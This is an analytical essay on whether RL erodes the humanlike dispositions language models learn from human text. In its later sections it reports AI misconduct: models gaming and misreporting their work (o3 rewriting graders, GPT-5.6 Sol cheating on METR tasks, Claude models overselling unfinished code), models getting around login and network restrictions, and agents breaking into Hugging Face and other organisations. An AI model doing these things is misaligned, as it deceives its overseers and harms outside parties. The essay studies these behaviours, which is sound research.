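The evidence for "no RL at all" is circumstantial. Outside observers inferred it from Sydney's behavior, the short development time and a Microsoft manager's description of the safety work, which didn't mention RL. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about releasing the model without more training, but didn't specify what kind. In March 2023, Mikhail Parakhin, a Microsoft executive who worked on Bing, said that its new chat modes used "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models". That shows Microsoft had RLHF versions by then, but not whether the launch version was one. *The New Yorker* later reported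 that Microsoft had used RLHF on its version of GPT-4, with hundreds of workers rating answers, but didn't make clear whether this happened before or after the launch.

Sydney probably had little or no RLHF, but it hasn't been proven that it had none. Byrnes's main point can still hold if it had a little, because human raters are unlikely to have rewarded a search assistant for jealousy or threats, so imitation is still the most likely source of that behavior.

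Parakhin's explanation of the long arguments also fits imitation. He said the model lost track of who had said what and continued the pattern. In human text, people who are arguing tend to keep arguing. Microsoft's quick fix was to limit conversation length.

But Sydney was much stranger than other chatbots of the time, which had also learned from human text. Imitation explains where jealousy could come from, but not why Sydney showed so much of it. Poorly chosen SFT examples may have contributed, and so may web search, which let Sydney read reports of its own outbursts and continue in the same role.

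Sydney is also an awkward example for Byrnes, because he earlier cautioned, when discussing its death threats, that language models might not generalize in a humanlike way. Sydney could have been playing a very human character, the spurned lover, and still have failed to generalize as a human would, since a human search assistant would rarely turn into one in the middle of a conversation.

Some of the bad characters in the training text are AIs. Marks and colleagues report that in one test, researchers wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's hidden reasoning, with words about not revealing its "secret goal". Claude completed the sentence with "making paperclips" and planned how to keep this hidden. Making paperclips is a stock goal for evil AIs in stories, and it is very hard to see how post-training could have rewarded it.

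### Predicting people without being like them

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on AI alignment, objects to calling language models imitators, because pretraining trains them to predict people, and a good predictor need not resemble what it predicts. It may need abilities that the writer lacked. For example, a web page might list the number 8,633 followed by its prime factors, 89 and 97. The person who made the list could choose the two primes and multiply them. The model gets 8,633 first, so to predict the rest it has to find the factors, which is much harder than multiplying when the numbers are large.

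On this view, a system quite unlike a person could produce humanlike text, just as a detective can predict what a murderer will do without wanting to kill anyone. A model's kind replies would then show only that it can predict what a kind person would write.

One weakness of the detective comparison is that a detective can think about murder without committing it, because his ideas about other people are separate from what makes him act. Language models seem to lack this separation. Templeton and colleagues (2024) found features that were strongly active on text in which humans were sycophantic, secretive or sarcastic. When they amplified these features, the Assistant began to behave the same way. This is good experimental support for Byrnes's claim that pretraining turns observations into behavior.

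Pretraining also gives a model little reason to develop a hidden agenda. The training text is fixed, so a model's prediction of the next word can't change what comes after it. A model would therefore gain nothing in training by trying to steer events, whereas RL rewards an agent for steering them.

Neither reply fully answers Yudkowsky. Both make it more likely that the Assistant's dispositions work like those of the characters in the text. But a model might still not extend those characters as a person would in situations that no human text describes, and a superhuman system would often be in such situations.

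### Is anyone behind the character?

People have the same disagreement about finished chatbots. Some describe a language model as a shoggoth, an alien creature from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, wearing a friendly mask. On this view, the language model has aims of its own and plays the Assistant only while doing so serves those aims. At the other extreme is the view that the language model is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims of its own. If so, alignment would mostly consist of giving the Assistant good intentions.

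Marks and colleagues also describe an intermediate possibility in which the language model uses a simple mechanism to switch between characters. Suppose developers train a chatbot to answer knowledgeably but to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The language model could simulate Alice, who knows everything up to 2025, and switch to Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020, whenever the Olympics come up. Bob would be honest in saying he doesn't know, and Alice would never be asked, so checking each character's honesty would not reveal that the chatbot is deceiving its user.

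The available tests don't settle the dispute. If the Assistant were a mask hiding an agent with its own goals, those goals might show up when a post-trained model writes something other than the Assistant's replies, but they usually don't. For example, when Claude Opus 4.6 was given the text "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as if it were part of a computer file, much as a base model might.

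But there are exceptions. In one experiment, a user said a coin toss would decide between two tasks. Heads meant a probability puzzle, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 likes, and tails meant a script for poisoning a city's water supply. The text stopped just before the result, and the language model continued the user's words. It wrote "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. The preference for the better task held across 50 variants, while the base model typically gave each side about 50 percent.

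So post-training changed the language model's predictions even when it was writing as someone other than the Assistant. That counts against the idea that a post-trained model is still a pure predictor of human text. People who hold the shoggoth view could say that the language model itself has acquired preferences. Those who hold the operating-system view could say that the Assistant's traits carry over into everything the model writes.

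The theory as a whole has a similar problem. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 said that this was incorrect and then immediately that it was correct, which people rarely do. Marks and colleagues suggest that the language model was trying to portray a consistent character and failed. That may be true, but if every inhuman behavior can count as a failed attempt at a human one, very little could count against the theory. They do say that text serving some purpose other than portraying the character, such as a coded message, would count against it. They are unsure how complete their account is and find it plausible that much more RL will make it less useful.

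### How much support does premise 1 have?

There is good evidence that language models get humanlike dispositions from imitation. The strongest is the steering experiments and the axis that Lu and colleagues found in base models, which together show where the traits come from and that they affect behavior. The main gap is that nobody has an equally capable language model that learned without human text to use as a control, so nobody can measure how much of a chatbot's character would have appeared anyway.

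The claim about decency has weaker support. Imitation supplies decent characters, but also spurned lovers, malicious programmers and paperclip-obsessed AIs. Getting a decent one depends largely on the prompts and the choice of examples in post-training. Byrnes can accept this, since his argument needs only that people who are nice in human text are mostly sincere, and Sydney's open hostility doesn't contradict that. The insecure code result is more of a problem for anyone who finds premise 1 reassuring, because narrow imitation learning undermined a decent character without any RL.

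## How far can reinforcement learning move a pretrained model?

A pretrained model can behave well or badly, and imitation has made some of these behaviors far more likely than others. Premise 3 of the interlude argument is that RL weakens what imitation supplied. Whether it can do so depends on how far RL can shift these probabilities. When RL includes a KL penalty, the possible shift is simple enough to calculate.

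### Training with a KL penalty

In this kind of training, the quantity to maximize is the average reward minus a charge for moving away from the starting model. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, write it in the standard form:

average reward − β × KL(new model, starting model)

The KL term averages ln(new probability / old probability) over the new model's own answers. It is zero if the probabilities have not changed. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

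At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another can't raise the total. That is only true if reward − β × ln(new probability / old probability) comes to the same number for every answer. Rearranging gives the solution:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the last step is to scale the results until they add up to 100 percent.

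Suppose a model given a programming task writes an honest solution 1 percent of the time, uses an exploit such as overwriting the tests 0.01 percent of the time, and otherwise fails and scores 0. The table shows what the model would end up doing after training under three sets of conditions.

| | Start | Both score 1, β = 0.1 | Honest scores 0.5, exploit 1, β = 0.1 | Honest scores 0.5, exploit 1, β = 0.05 |
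|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solution | 1% | 98.6% | 32% | 0.5% |
| Exploit | 0.01% | 1% | 47% | 99.5% |
| Failure | 98.99% | 0.4% | 21% | under 0.01% |

If both answers score 1, RL multiplies the probability of each by exp(10), or about 22,000, before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. The honest solution was a hundred times as likely as the exploit before RL, and it still is. RL has made the model much better at the task without changing the preference for honesty it learned from imitation.

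The honest solution might score only 0.5 on average because honest attempts often fail the tests, while overwriting the tests always scores 1. With β at 0.1, training then raises the probability of the exploit relative to the honest solution by a factor of exp(0.5 / 0.1), or about 148. That makes the exploit more likely even if the pretrained model favored the honest solution by a hundred to one. Halving β squares the factor to about 22,000. In general, the exploit overcomes a hundred-to-one disadvantage once the gap in reward exceeds 4.6 times β.

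So a KL penalty protects humanlike behavior well if bad behavior scores no better than good behavior, but poorly if it scores much better. However, the formula describes a perfectly trained model, and real runs stop before reaching that point. It also treats each answer separately, but a network shares its weights across tasks, so reinforcing an exploit on one task can make exploits more likely on others.

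### Training without one

A lot of recent RLVR has no KL penalty. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) left the penalty out when they compared training algorithms in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, to avoid constraining what the model learned. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) also omitted it in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, and cited other recent work that does the same.

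Without the penalty, the objective is just the average reward. If the exploit scores 1 and the honest solution 0.5, the optimal model uses the exploit every time, however rare it was at the start. If both score 1, any mix of the two is optimal, and the result depends on how training happens to go. The honest solution then has an advantage because it turns up a hundred times as often, so training reinforces it sooner and more.

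A very weak penalty is not much different from no penalty. Yue and colleagues tried one with β = 0.001. By the formula, if training ran to completion, a full point of reward would multiply an answer's odds by exp(1,000), which is enough to overcome any realistic head start another answer had from pretraining.

Many algorithms also use clipping, which limits how much each update can change the model. The limit is relative to a recent version of the model, not the original, so many small changes can still add up to a large one.

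RL is limited in practice because it can only reinforce answers the model produces. In GRPO, a widely used RLVR algorithm, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem. Each attempt's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes attempts with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If one attempt in eight passes, its advantage is about 2.6 and each failed attempt gets about −0.4. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that this is most likely to happen on the hardest problems.

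This partly weakens and partly supports the interlude argument. Reinforcement learning can't reinforce an exploit that the model would never try. But if the model has a 0.01 percent chance of trying an exploit on each attempt, it has about a 55 percent chance of trying it at least once when it makes 8 attempts at each of 1,000 similar tasks. Developers train on far more attempts than that.

### Counting bits

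Byrnes argues that language models still get most of their ability from imitation. One of his arguments uses a made-up example of a hard proof, in which pretraining doubles the chance of success about 156 times and all the later stages together double it about 8 times. He calls these doublings "bits of selection".

Byrnes's other reason is that RL provides very little information for the computing it uses. When a model trains on 10,000 words of human text, it gets a correction at every word. When it writes 10,000 words of reasoning and a checker marks the answer right or wrong, the mark carries at most one bit of information, and only about 0.08 bits on average if 1 percent of attempts succeed. He estimates that even if RLVR took half of all training compute, it might supply only 0.01 percent of the information. He also takes it as a sign of RL's limited influence that people can still read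 most models' reasoning.

Nobody outside the companies knows RL's share of compute in the leading models. Byrnes repeats one guess of 20 percent and says it could be over 50. Either figure would fit his argument, because he thinks RLVR uses most of its compute to generate attempts and makes relatively few weight updates (*Foom & Doom 2*).

A company will move compute from pretraining into RL until a bit more of either is worth about the same. Large increases in pretraining now bring small gains, and much of what pretraining teaches has no commercial value, so RL can receive a high share of compute even though it teaches so little. A share of 20 percent would show that RL is useful at the margin, not that it had produced 20 percent of the model's ability or character.

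A good reply to Byrnes is that pretraining mostly supplies facts with no bearing on alignment, while changing a model's goals may take very few bits. In the second case in the table, the rate at which the model used the exploit to cheat on the task rose from 0.01 percent to 47 percent, a factor of about 4,700, or about 12 bits.

Byrnes accepts that some bits matter more than others, but he denies that pretraining supplies only facts. A base model will continue "I'm cold" with something like "so I'm going to put on my coat", which already looks like pursuing a goal. If developers give the model tools, the same prediction can become an action. He also says he can't calculate from first principles how quickly RL dilutes a model's niceness.

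I think the reply succeeds against any attempt to draw reassurance from the totals.

Human text is full of cheating, and RL needs only a few bits to make a rare behavior common. So 156 bits would be a strong barrier only if RL had to create cheating from nothing.

### Can RL teach a model to solve new problems?

Researchers have tested how much RL adds by giving the model from before RL many more tries. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model that solves a problem in only 1 percent of attempts has about a 92 percent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If RL only makes existing solutions more frequent, the earlier model should catch up with the RL-trained model as k grows.

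Yue and colleagues compared models of up to 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on math, programming and visual problems, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The RL-trained models solved more problems when given few attempts, but the starting models solved more when given many. In one run on competition math, RL raised the share of test problems solved in a single attempt from 10.2 to 28.3 percent, but lowered the share solved at least once in 256 attempts from 69.1 to 63.9 percent. On a set of 30 contest problems, a base model solved 23 and its RL-trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

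With that many attempts, a model could get the right number by luck, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. In one set, the base model solved 25 of these problems, and for 24 of them at least one attempt had valid reasoning. The researchers also found that the base model gave high probability to the RL-trained model's solutions.

The best-known opposing result is *ProRL* (2025), by Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer, over 3,000 steps, on a mix of tasks that included math, code, science and logic puzzles. They reported that RL could find new ways to solve problems, including on tasks where the starting model failed no matter how many attempts it got.

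Byrnes doubts that the paper proves this. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and the starting model gets each step right 10 percent of the time. Its chance of getting them all right is 10⁻²⁰, so it will never succeed in any practical number of attempts. If RL raises each step to 95 percent, the chance becomes 36 percent. The model then goes from never solving the problem to solving it regularly, even though it could already do each step some of the time.

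This example also shows that RL can contribute more than 8 bits, since going from a probability of 10⁻²⁰ to 36 percent takes about 65 bits. Byrnes replies that a long solution would also have been far less likely before pretraining, so pretraining would still have supplied most of the total.

Work from 2026 has not settled the dispute. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released RL models with their starting models on physics and math. When the limit on answer length was tight, most of the change came from whether the model finished within it. With a looser limit, the RL models were right more often on problems that both could finish. Problems that only the RL model could solve added at most 2.1 percentage points to the score. Yang checked 144 physics problems that seemed to be of this kind and confirmed only 3.5 percent of them. But the starting models had already learned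 to reason by imitating stronger models, so these results don't show what RL adds to a raw base model.

Cai and colleagues found that ordinary RLVR lowered pass@256 by 0.5 points on average. They then added 20 worked solutions from a teacher model in each round of training, for problems at the edge of what the model being trained could solve. This small amount of imitation gave RL solutions to reinforce, and pass@256 rose 9.8 points above that of the starting models.

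Other results favor the ProRL side:

- *AuXSpec* (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter model to write formal descriptions of what programs should do. After 256 attempts per problem, the RL model had solved 96.3 percent and its starting model 85.7 percent. The RL model alone solved 33 problems, and the starting model alone solved one.
- *KARL* (2026) trained GLM 4.5 Air on tasks in which the model acts as an agent. The trained model's best of two attempts beat the original's best of sixteen. Sixteen is a small number for this purpose, since the original might have caught up later.
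- *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) changed the training objective and beat the base model even at very large k in most of its tests.

*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the two sides. The experiments used an artificial grammar, which let the researchers control what the model had learned before RL. The pretrained model solved none of the hardest problems in 1,024 attempts, but after RL it solved them within 16. It had already learned the basic operations and some weak, short chains of them, which RL strengthened and assembled into complete procedures.

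These results suggest that RL mostly makes existing solutions more reliable, and that it can sometimes combine familiar steps into procedures the starting model would almost never produce. This is far less than RL did for AlphaZero, which learned to play chess entirely through RL. But most of these tests used small open models, and the leading companies' models may have had far more RL.

Yue's result shows that the base model could already produce the RL model's solutions, given enough attempts. Even that is little reassurance about character, because a user usually sees only one attempt. If RL took a model from lying in one conversation in a thousand to lying in half of them, users would be worse off even though the base model could already lie.

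### How much changes inside the model?

Another way to measure RL's effect is to compare the weights before and after. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, found that RL left between 68.5 and 96 percent of a model's weights effectively unchanged. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight from pretraining to large-scale RL, the figure was 86 percent. SFT left only 6 to 15 percent unchanged. When the researchers repeated two of the RL runs and updated only the weights that had changed the first time, they got almost the same models.

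Rounding explains much of this. Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99 percent of weights get a nonzero update at every step of RL, but the updates are tiny. Models usually run in a number format called BF16, which can't represent a change smaller than roughly 1/256 of a weight's size. A weight of 0.02 would have to change by about 0.00008, but a typical update is about 0.000003. The training program keeps a more precise copy of the weight, where small updates add up, so the BF16 weight will change after about 26 updates in the same direction. If the updates go in different directions, they can cancel out, and the BF16 weight may never change.

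Zhu and colleagues used a method suited to this format and got lower figures, with 36 to 92 percent of weights unchanged. The longest runs changed the most weights. Three RL runs from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model left 46 to 54 percent of its weights unchanged, while ProRL and its successor left 38 and 36 percent. Small changes in current models are therefore weak evidence about models trained with much more RL.

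Zhu and colleagues also found that RL tends to avoid changing the weights that matter most to the pretrained network's main structure, whereas SFT targets them. This fits the view that RL adjusts a pretrained model without rebuilding it. But we can't tell from the number of weights changed how the model's behavior will change.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, measured behavior directly by having an RL-trained model and its base model, each with 4 billion parameters, write solutions to 120 contest problems together. The base model chose each token (a word or part of a word), and the RL model's choice replaced it only where the two models favored different tokens, which was at about 4 percent of positions. The base model alone solved 10 percent of problems per attempt, the RL model alone solved 19.3 percent, and the combination solved 18.4 percent. The combination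 therefore achieved about 90 percent of the RL model's improvement over the base model.

The RL model often began its answers with "Alright", and forcing the base model to begin with that word alone raised its score to 13.2 percent. Each word taken from the RL model changes the text that the base model is continuing, so a few of them can redirect an entire answer. The answers that combined both models' words were almost twice as long as the base model's own.

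In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) looked for the same thing in the models' internal activity. They used sparse autoencoders to sort the sentences in a model's reasoning into 5 to 15 kinds, such as checking a result or backtracking. For each kind, they found a vector that made the base model produce that kind of sentence when added to its activity. Then they ran the base model and, wherever its next word differed from the trained model's, used the trained model's activity to decide which vector to add.

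This recovered about 76 percent of the gap in math performance between the base model and the trained one for models trained by RL, but only 11 percent for models that had learned to reason by SFT on another model's solutions. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already knows, while SFT of this kind teaches it new ones. The experiment covers only math, and about a quarter of the gap remains unexplained even for the RL models.

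The finding supports Byrnes's claim that imitation supplies most of the ability. It is less reassuring about decency, because a lot of decency depends on when people use the abilities they have. Most people know how to lie, flatter and hide a mistake, but honest people seldom do. A model has learned from human text both how to admit that its code doesn't work and how to cover that up. RL could make it much less honest just by teaching it to cover up failures more often.

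### Does reward make a model want reward?

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that training a model on a score need not make it want a high score. In ordinary RL, the reward is a number that the training program uses to adjust the model's weights. The adjustment strengthens whatever thinking led to the rewarded action, so a desire for reward gets stronger only if the model already had one and acted on it.

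On Turner's account, training strengthens whatever thinking led the model to pass the tests. If the model fixed a bug because it was trying to do what the user asked, training strengthens its tendency to do what users ask. If it overwrote the tests instead, the thinking that gets strengthened might be a narrow habit of editing test files, which need not involve any thought about scores. Similarly, the boat that circled in the lagoon could have been following steering habits that had earned points, without wanting points.

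This supports the view that humanlike dispositions will last, because if a pretrained model mostly succeeds through humanlike motives, RL could reinforce those motives along with the skill. It also weakens any version of premise 5 that goes directly from "training rewarded high scores" to "the model cares only about high scores".

But Turner's argument doesn't rule out a model that cares about its score. Language models have been trained on plenty of text about RL, tests and graders, so a thought like "what will the checker accept?" may well occur to them. If that thought leads to reward, training will strengthen it, and it has an advantage over more decent motives wherever the checker has a loophole.

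We can use the formula for the KL penalty to estimate how much that might matter. Suppose that trying to help the user and trying to satisfy the checker score equally well on 90 percent of tasks, but the other 10 percent have a loophole, so that helping scores 0.5 and satisfying the checker scores 1. If the model had to think the same way on every task, trying to satisfy the checker would have an average advantage of only 0.05. With β = 0.1, the odds of the model thinking that way would rise by a factor of about 1.6. If the model could instead recognize the tasks with loopholes and change its thinking only on those, the odds would rise by a factor of about 148 on those tasks and stay the same on the rest.

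A real model probably falls somewhere between the two cases, because its habits are partly connected. In the first case, the model becomes slightly ruthless in everything it does, while in the second it cheats heavily on some tasks and remains decent on the others. Premise 3 depends on the ruthlessness spreading, and the mathematics doesn't determine whether it will.

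## Has specification gaming returned in language models?

RLVR became a standard part of training after OpenAI released o1. By mid-2025, outside testers were finding behavior in language models that resembled the boat circling in the lagoon. They have kept finding it since, although some models do it much less than others.

### METR's tests of o3

METR, which tests what AI systems can do, gives models programming and AI research tasks and scores the results. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) deals mostly with o3, one of OpenAI's successors to o1. One task asked o3 to write a fast program for a calculation. Its program skipped the calculation and returned the correct answer that the scoring software had already computed. The program also interfered with the timing, so it appeared to run almost instantly. In another task, o3 replaced the grading software with a version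 that always gave a perfect score.

o3 did this sort of thing in 0.7 percent of runs on HCAST, a large set of software tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, which works out to at least 30 percent of runs. On one RE-Bench task, o3 did it every time. METR thinks this may be because o3 could read the whole scoring program on RE-Bench, which made the program easier to bypass and may have prompted o3 to consider doing so. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder. Both rates could be too low, because METR's two detection methods each missed cases that the other found.

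METR then asked o3 whether its plan for the fast program matched the user's intention, and o3 answered no all 10 times. On some other tasks it reliably answered yes, so part of the behavior may come from a mistaken idea of what the task allows. But explicit instructions didn't help much. When METR told o3 not to cheat, or to solve the task in the intended way, it planned to cheat in most of its 20 runs. When METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences, o3 planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs, though it could probably tell that the story was contrived.

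METR had also paid people to do its tasks, with more money for higher scores. It knows of only one who cheated the way the models did. The comparison isn't quite fair, because people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few used them.

A model gets no reward for its score in METR's tests, so something else must lead it to cheat. METR's explanation is that the model learned to cheat during RL and kept doing so on tasks that looked similar. In a task about programming contests, the model often wrote code to read the contest answers, although nobody had given it any. This supports METR's explanation, because code with nothing to read is more easily explained as a habit that had earned reward before than as a response to the task.

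### A measurement that depends on the cheating

By June 2026, cheating had become common enough to spoil one of METR's main measurements, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test uses more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to an entire day.

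METR (2026) estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at about 11.3 hours when it counted cheating as failure, its usual rule. The estimate rose to over 270 hours when METR counted cheating as success. When METR discarded the runs with cheating, the estimate was 71 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

To see how the results can differ so much, suppose a model makes ten attempts at day-long tasks, the longest in the test. It solves three honestly, cheats on five and fails two. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 30 percent, which is below half, so its horizon is under a day. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 80 percent, still above half on the longest tasks, so the testers have to extrapolate to estimate the horizon. Discarding the attempts where it cheated gives 60 percent, but from only five attempts.

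The real data had the same problem. Discarding the attempts it flagged as cheating left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, so it must have flagged every usable attempt at them. The 11.3-hour figure may be too low, because Sol might have solved some of those tasks if cheating had been impossible. METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measure of Sol's ability.

METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same supporting software. In one case, Sol used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a hidden test suite. METR cautions that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says this did not change its conclusions.

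### Overselling on work that is hard to check

In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt described a less blatant form of gaming in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published by the AI safety organization Redwood Research. He had worked mostly with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, often running them on their own on very difficult projects. He found that they often oversold their work, played down problems, and claimed to have finished when they clearly hadn't.

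In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to restructure a program so that users could interrupt it. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program running on the old ones. The existing tests passed because they still tested the old code. In its summary, the model wrote that it had kept the old versions for backward compatibility, which made it sound as if the job was done. When Greenblatt asked whether it had made the change, it answered that it hadn't.

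A second model acting as a reviewer caught some of these problems, but the first model's confident write-up sometimes fooled it. When a reviewer pointed out missing work, the first model might claim to be short of time, although it had no time limit.

Greenblatt also saw outright cheating. On some kinds of tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated well over half the time. These tasks were very hard, had no clean automatic score, and offered a way to cheat that was close to legitimate work. For example, a model may need to simulate part of a system while it builds the rest, and might then present the simulated results as real.

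This is one experienced user's account, and he says his unusual projects probably made the problem worse. He expects people who work closely with a model on ordinary programming to see less of it. He saw more cheating from Opus 4.6 than from Opus 4.5, but he had moved to harder tasks at about the same time.

Greenblatt calls the tendency "apparent-success-seeking". He suspects that it is a patchwork of habits rather than a coherent hidden goal, and that these habits scored well in training because graders can reward hard-to-check work that only looks finished. He gave a 70 percent chance that the behavior he described would be greatly reduced within a year, but he thought it very likely that something similar would persist on tasks where even human experts disagree about what a good answer is.

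### Successive Claude models

Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes about new models, show some clear falls in specification gaming, so gaming has not grown with every generation.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, released in April, reports a review of several hundred thousand transcripts from the model's training. In about 0.05 percent of training episodes, the model tried to get around network restrictions and download something that would let it skip the work, and it succeeded in about 0.01 percent of episodes. Anthropic also gave the model programming problems that have no legitimate solution, and found that it cheated slightly less often than earlier Claude models. Greenblatt was less impressed because, by his reading, it still cheated about 20 percent of the time when the instructions clearly prohibited it.

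Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, provides a broader comparison. Another Claude model, Opus 4.8, judged whether each training episode involved cheating.

| Share of training episodes | Earlier Claude models | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating that earned a reward, in a large family of coding tasks | 0.12% to 0.44% | about 0.06% |
| Attempts to cheat, in environments shared with recent models | up to about 28% | about 20% |
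| Final report contradicts what the model did, in shared environments | 0.59% (Opus 4.6), 0.46% (Sonnet 4.6), 0.16% to 0.30% (newer models) | 0.18% |

The first row depends on the scoring software as well as the model. If developers close a loophole, rewarded cheating falls even if the model tries to cheat just as often. Attempts are a better measure of the model's inclination to cheat, and they remained common, although Anthropic warns that whether an attempt was actually bad often depends on context.

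Comparing models on the same tasks can also mislead. Greenblatt argues that misbehavior is most common near the limit of a model's ability, and that this limit moves with each release. A newer model may cheat less on an old task just because it can now do the task honestly.

Honesty about coding work seems to have improved too. Digital Applied (2026), a commercial blog, reports a test in which Claude models described a coding session that had left tests failing and features unbuilt. Sonnet 4.6 wrote dishonest summaries 65.2 percent of the time, compared with 3.7 percent for Opus 4.8 and 6.0 percent for Mythos 5.

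Computer use looked much worse. Some of Mythos 5.1's training tasks began at a login screen but didn't supply a password, so the model could make progress only by guessing one or getting around the login. In a separate test with different tasks, every Claude model Anthropic had released tried to guess login details in every run. Mythos 5.1 tried something more serious in about 20 percent of runs. Anthropic then checked all its computer-use environments and found that around half either rewarded hacking or made it possible.

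### Awareness of the grader

To exploit a grader on purpose, a model has to consider what the grader will accept. In its *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026), Anthropic looked for signs of this in coding tasks. It used a natural language autoencoder, a tool that turns a model's internal activity into short written descriptions. The tool can produce made-up descriptions, so Anthropic checked its results against a simpler measure of the same activity.

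The model usually seemed only to assume that something would grade it. Anthropic calls awareness of a grader "exploitative" when the model is also working out how to please it. The exploitative kind appeared almost only in environments scored by another model that was relatively easy to exploit. Digital Applied reports that about 24 percent of training episodes in those environments showed unspoken awareness of a grader, including 6 percent that showed the exploitative kind.

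Anthropic then weakened the model's internal signals for grader awareness. The model made fewer remarks about its own good conduct, flagged fewer minor decisions as judgment calls, and scored lower with the grader, but the code it wrote stayed broadly the same. Awareness of the grader therefore mainly affected how the model presented its work. Anthropic didn't try strengthening the signals, which would have tested more directly the worry that grader awareness increases cheating.

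The signals were much weaker in transcripts of real use inside the company. That is reassuring if the model tries to please graders only during training. But it also means a developer can't assume good behavior in training will carry over to real use. Anthropic ran these tests on a version of Mythos 5 that differed in important ways from the released one.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in, although they should have been isolated from one another. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

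This is much more serious than editing a test file, because the agents harmed an outside company. Their apparent motive also fits the interlude argument well, since RL could easily reinforce an interest in how the scorer works. But the agents were taking a hacking test, so attacking computer systems was close to their assigned task. A model that goes too far in such a test may be less likely to attack anyone during ordinary work, such as fixing a spreadsheet.

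That same month, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three outside organizations during badly configured cybersecurity tests. It later raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after these disclosures. In September, Anthropic reported a milder case, in which Fable 5.1, the general-release version of Mythos 5.1, read files outside its permitted area in one of thousands of trials. The company acknowledged that its internal evaluations had missed the recent incidents, which outside evaluators caught. The low rates in its system cards therefore don't rule out rare but serious behavior.

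### Is reinforcement learning the cause?

Byrnes suggested in August 2026 that each training signal produces its own kind of misbehavior.

| Training signal | Misbehavior he expects | His examples |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation (pretraining and SFT) | Any of the human vices | Sydney, emergent misalignment |
| Human approval (RLHF) | Flattery | A version of GPT-4o that praised its users excessively |
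| An automatic check (RLVR) | Ruthless literal-mindedness, like a genie that grants the exact words of a wish | The Hugging Face incident |
| Another model's approval (RLAIF) | Lying and trickery where the judge is easy to fool | Greenblatt's account |

Byrnes expects that the more a model is trained on any one signal, the more it will show the misbehavior associated with that signal. He thinks a model trained with both RLVR and RLAIF would try to work out which kind of test it was facing and behave accordingly. He says language models are not his main field and that he relies on other people's reports of using them.

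The table accounts for a lot of the evidence, but the examples in it can't also be used to test it. The Mythos 5 results are better support, because Anthropic found exploitative awareness mostly where another model was the judge, and it mainly affected presentation. Greenblatt's experience fits less well, because he saw the most brazen cheating on tasks without a clean automatic score, where the table implies that cheating should be subtler.

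To show that RL causes gaming, researchers would ideally train two copies of a model, one in environments with loopholes and one in the same environments with the loopholes closed, and then test both on new tasks. None of the evidence on the leading models comes from an experiment like that. Comparing a model before and after RL is less conclusive because RL also makes the model more capable, so the earlier version may cheat less only because it is worse at operating a computer.

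Tracking a model during training is the closest thing to a comparison of more and less RL, and the results are mixed. In the modified version of Mythos 5, awareness of the grader rose during training in the environments that were easier to exploit. Mythos 5.1 cheated successfully at roughly the same rate throughout RL. After Anthropic controlled for task type and length, the rate at which it mentioned a grader also stayed roughly the same.

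If RL were steadily teaching Mythos 5.1 to game its tasks, those rates should have risen. But the model already mentioned a grader in most of its long coding episodes at the start of RL. It might have learned this from human text about tests and graders, or from text written by other models, which Anthropic includes in its training data. Byrnes points out that a model trained by SFT on the outputs of a ruthless RL model can become ruthless too. So even though the rates stayed flat, the habit could have come originally from RL on another model.

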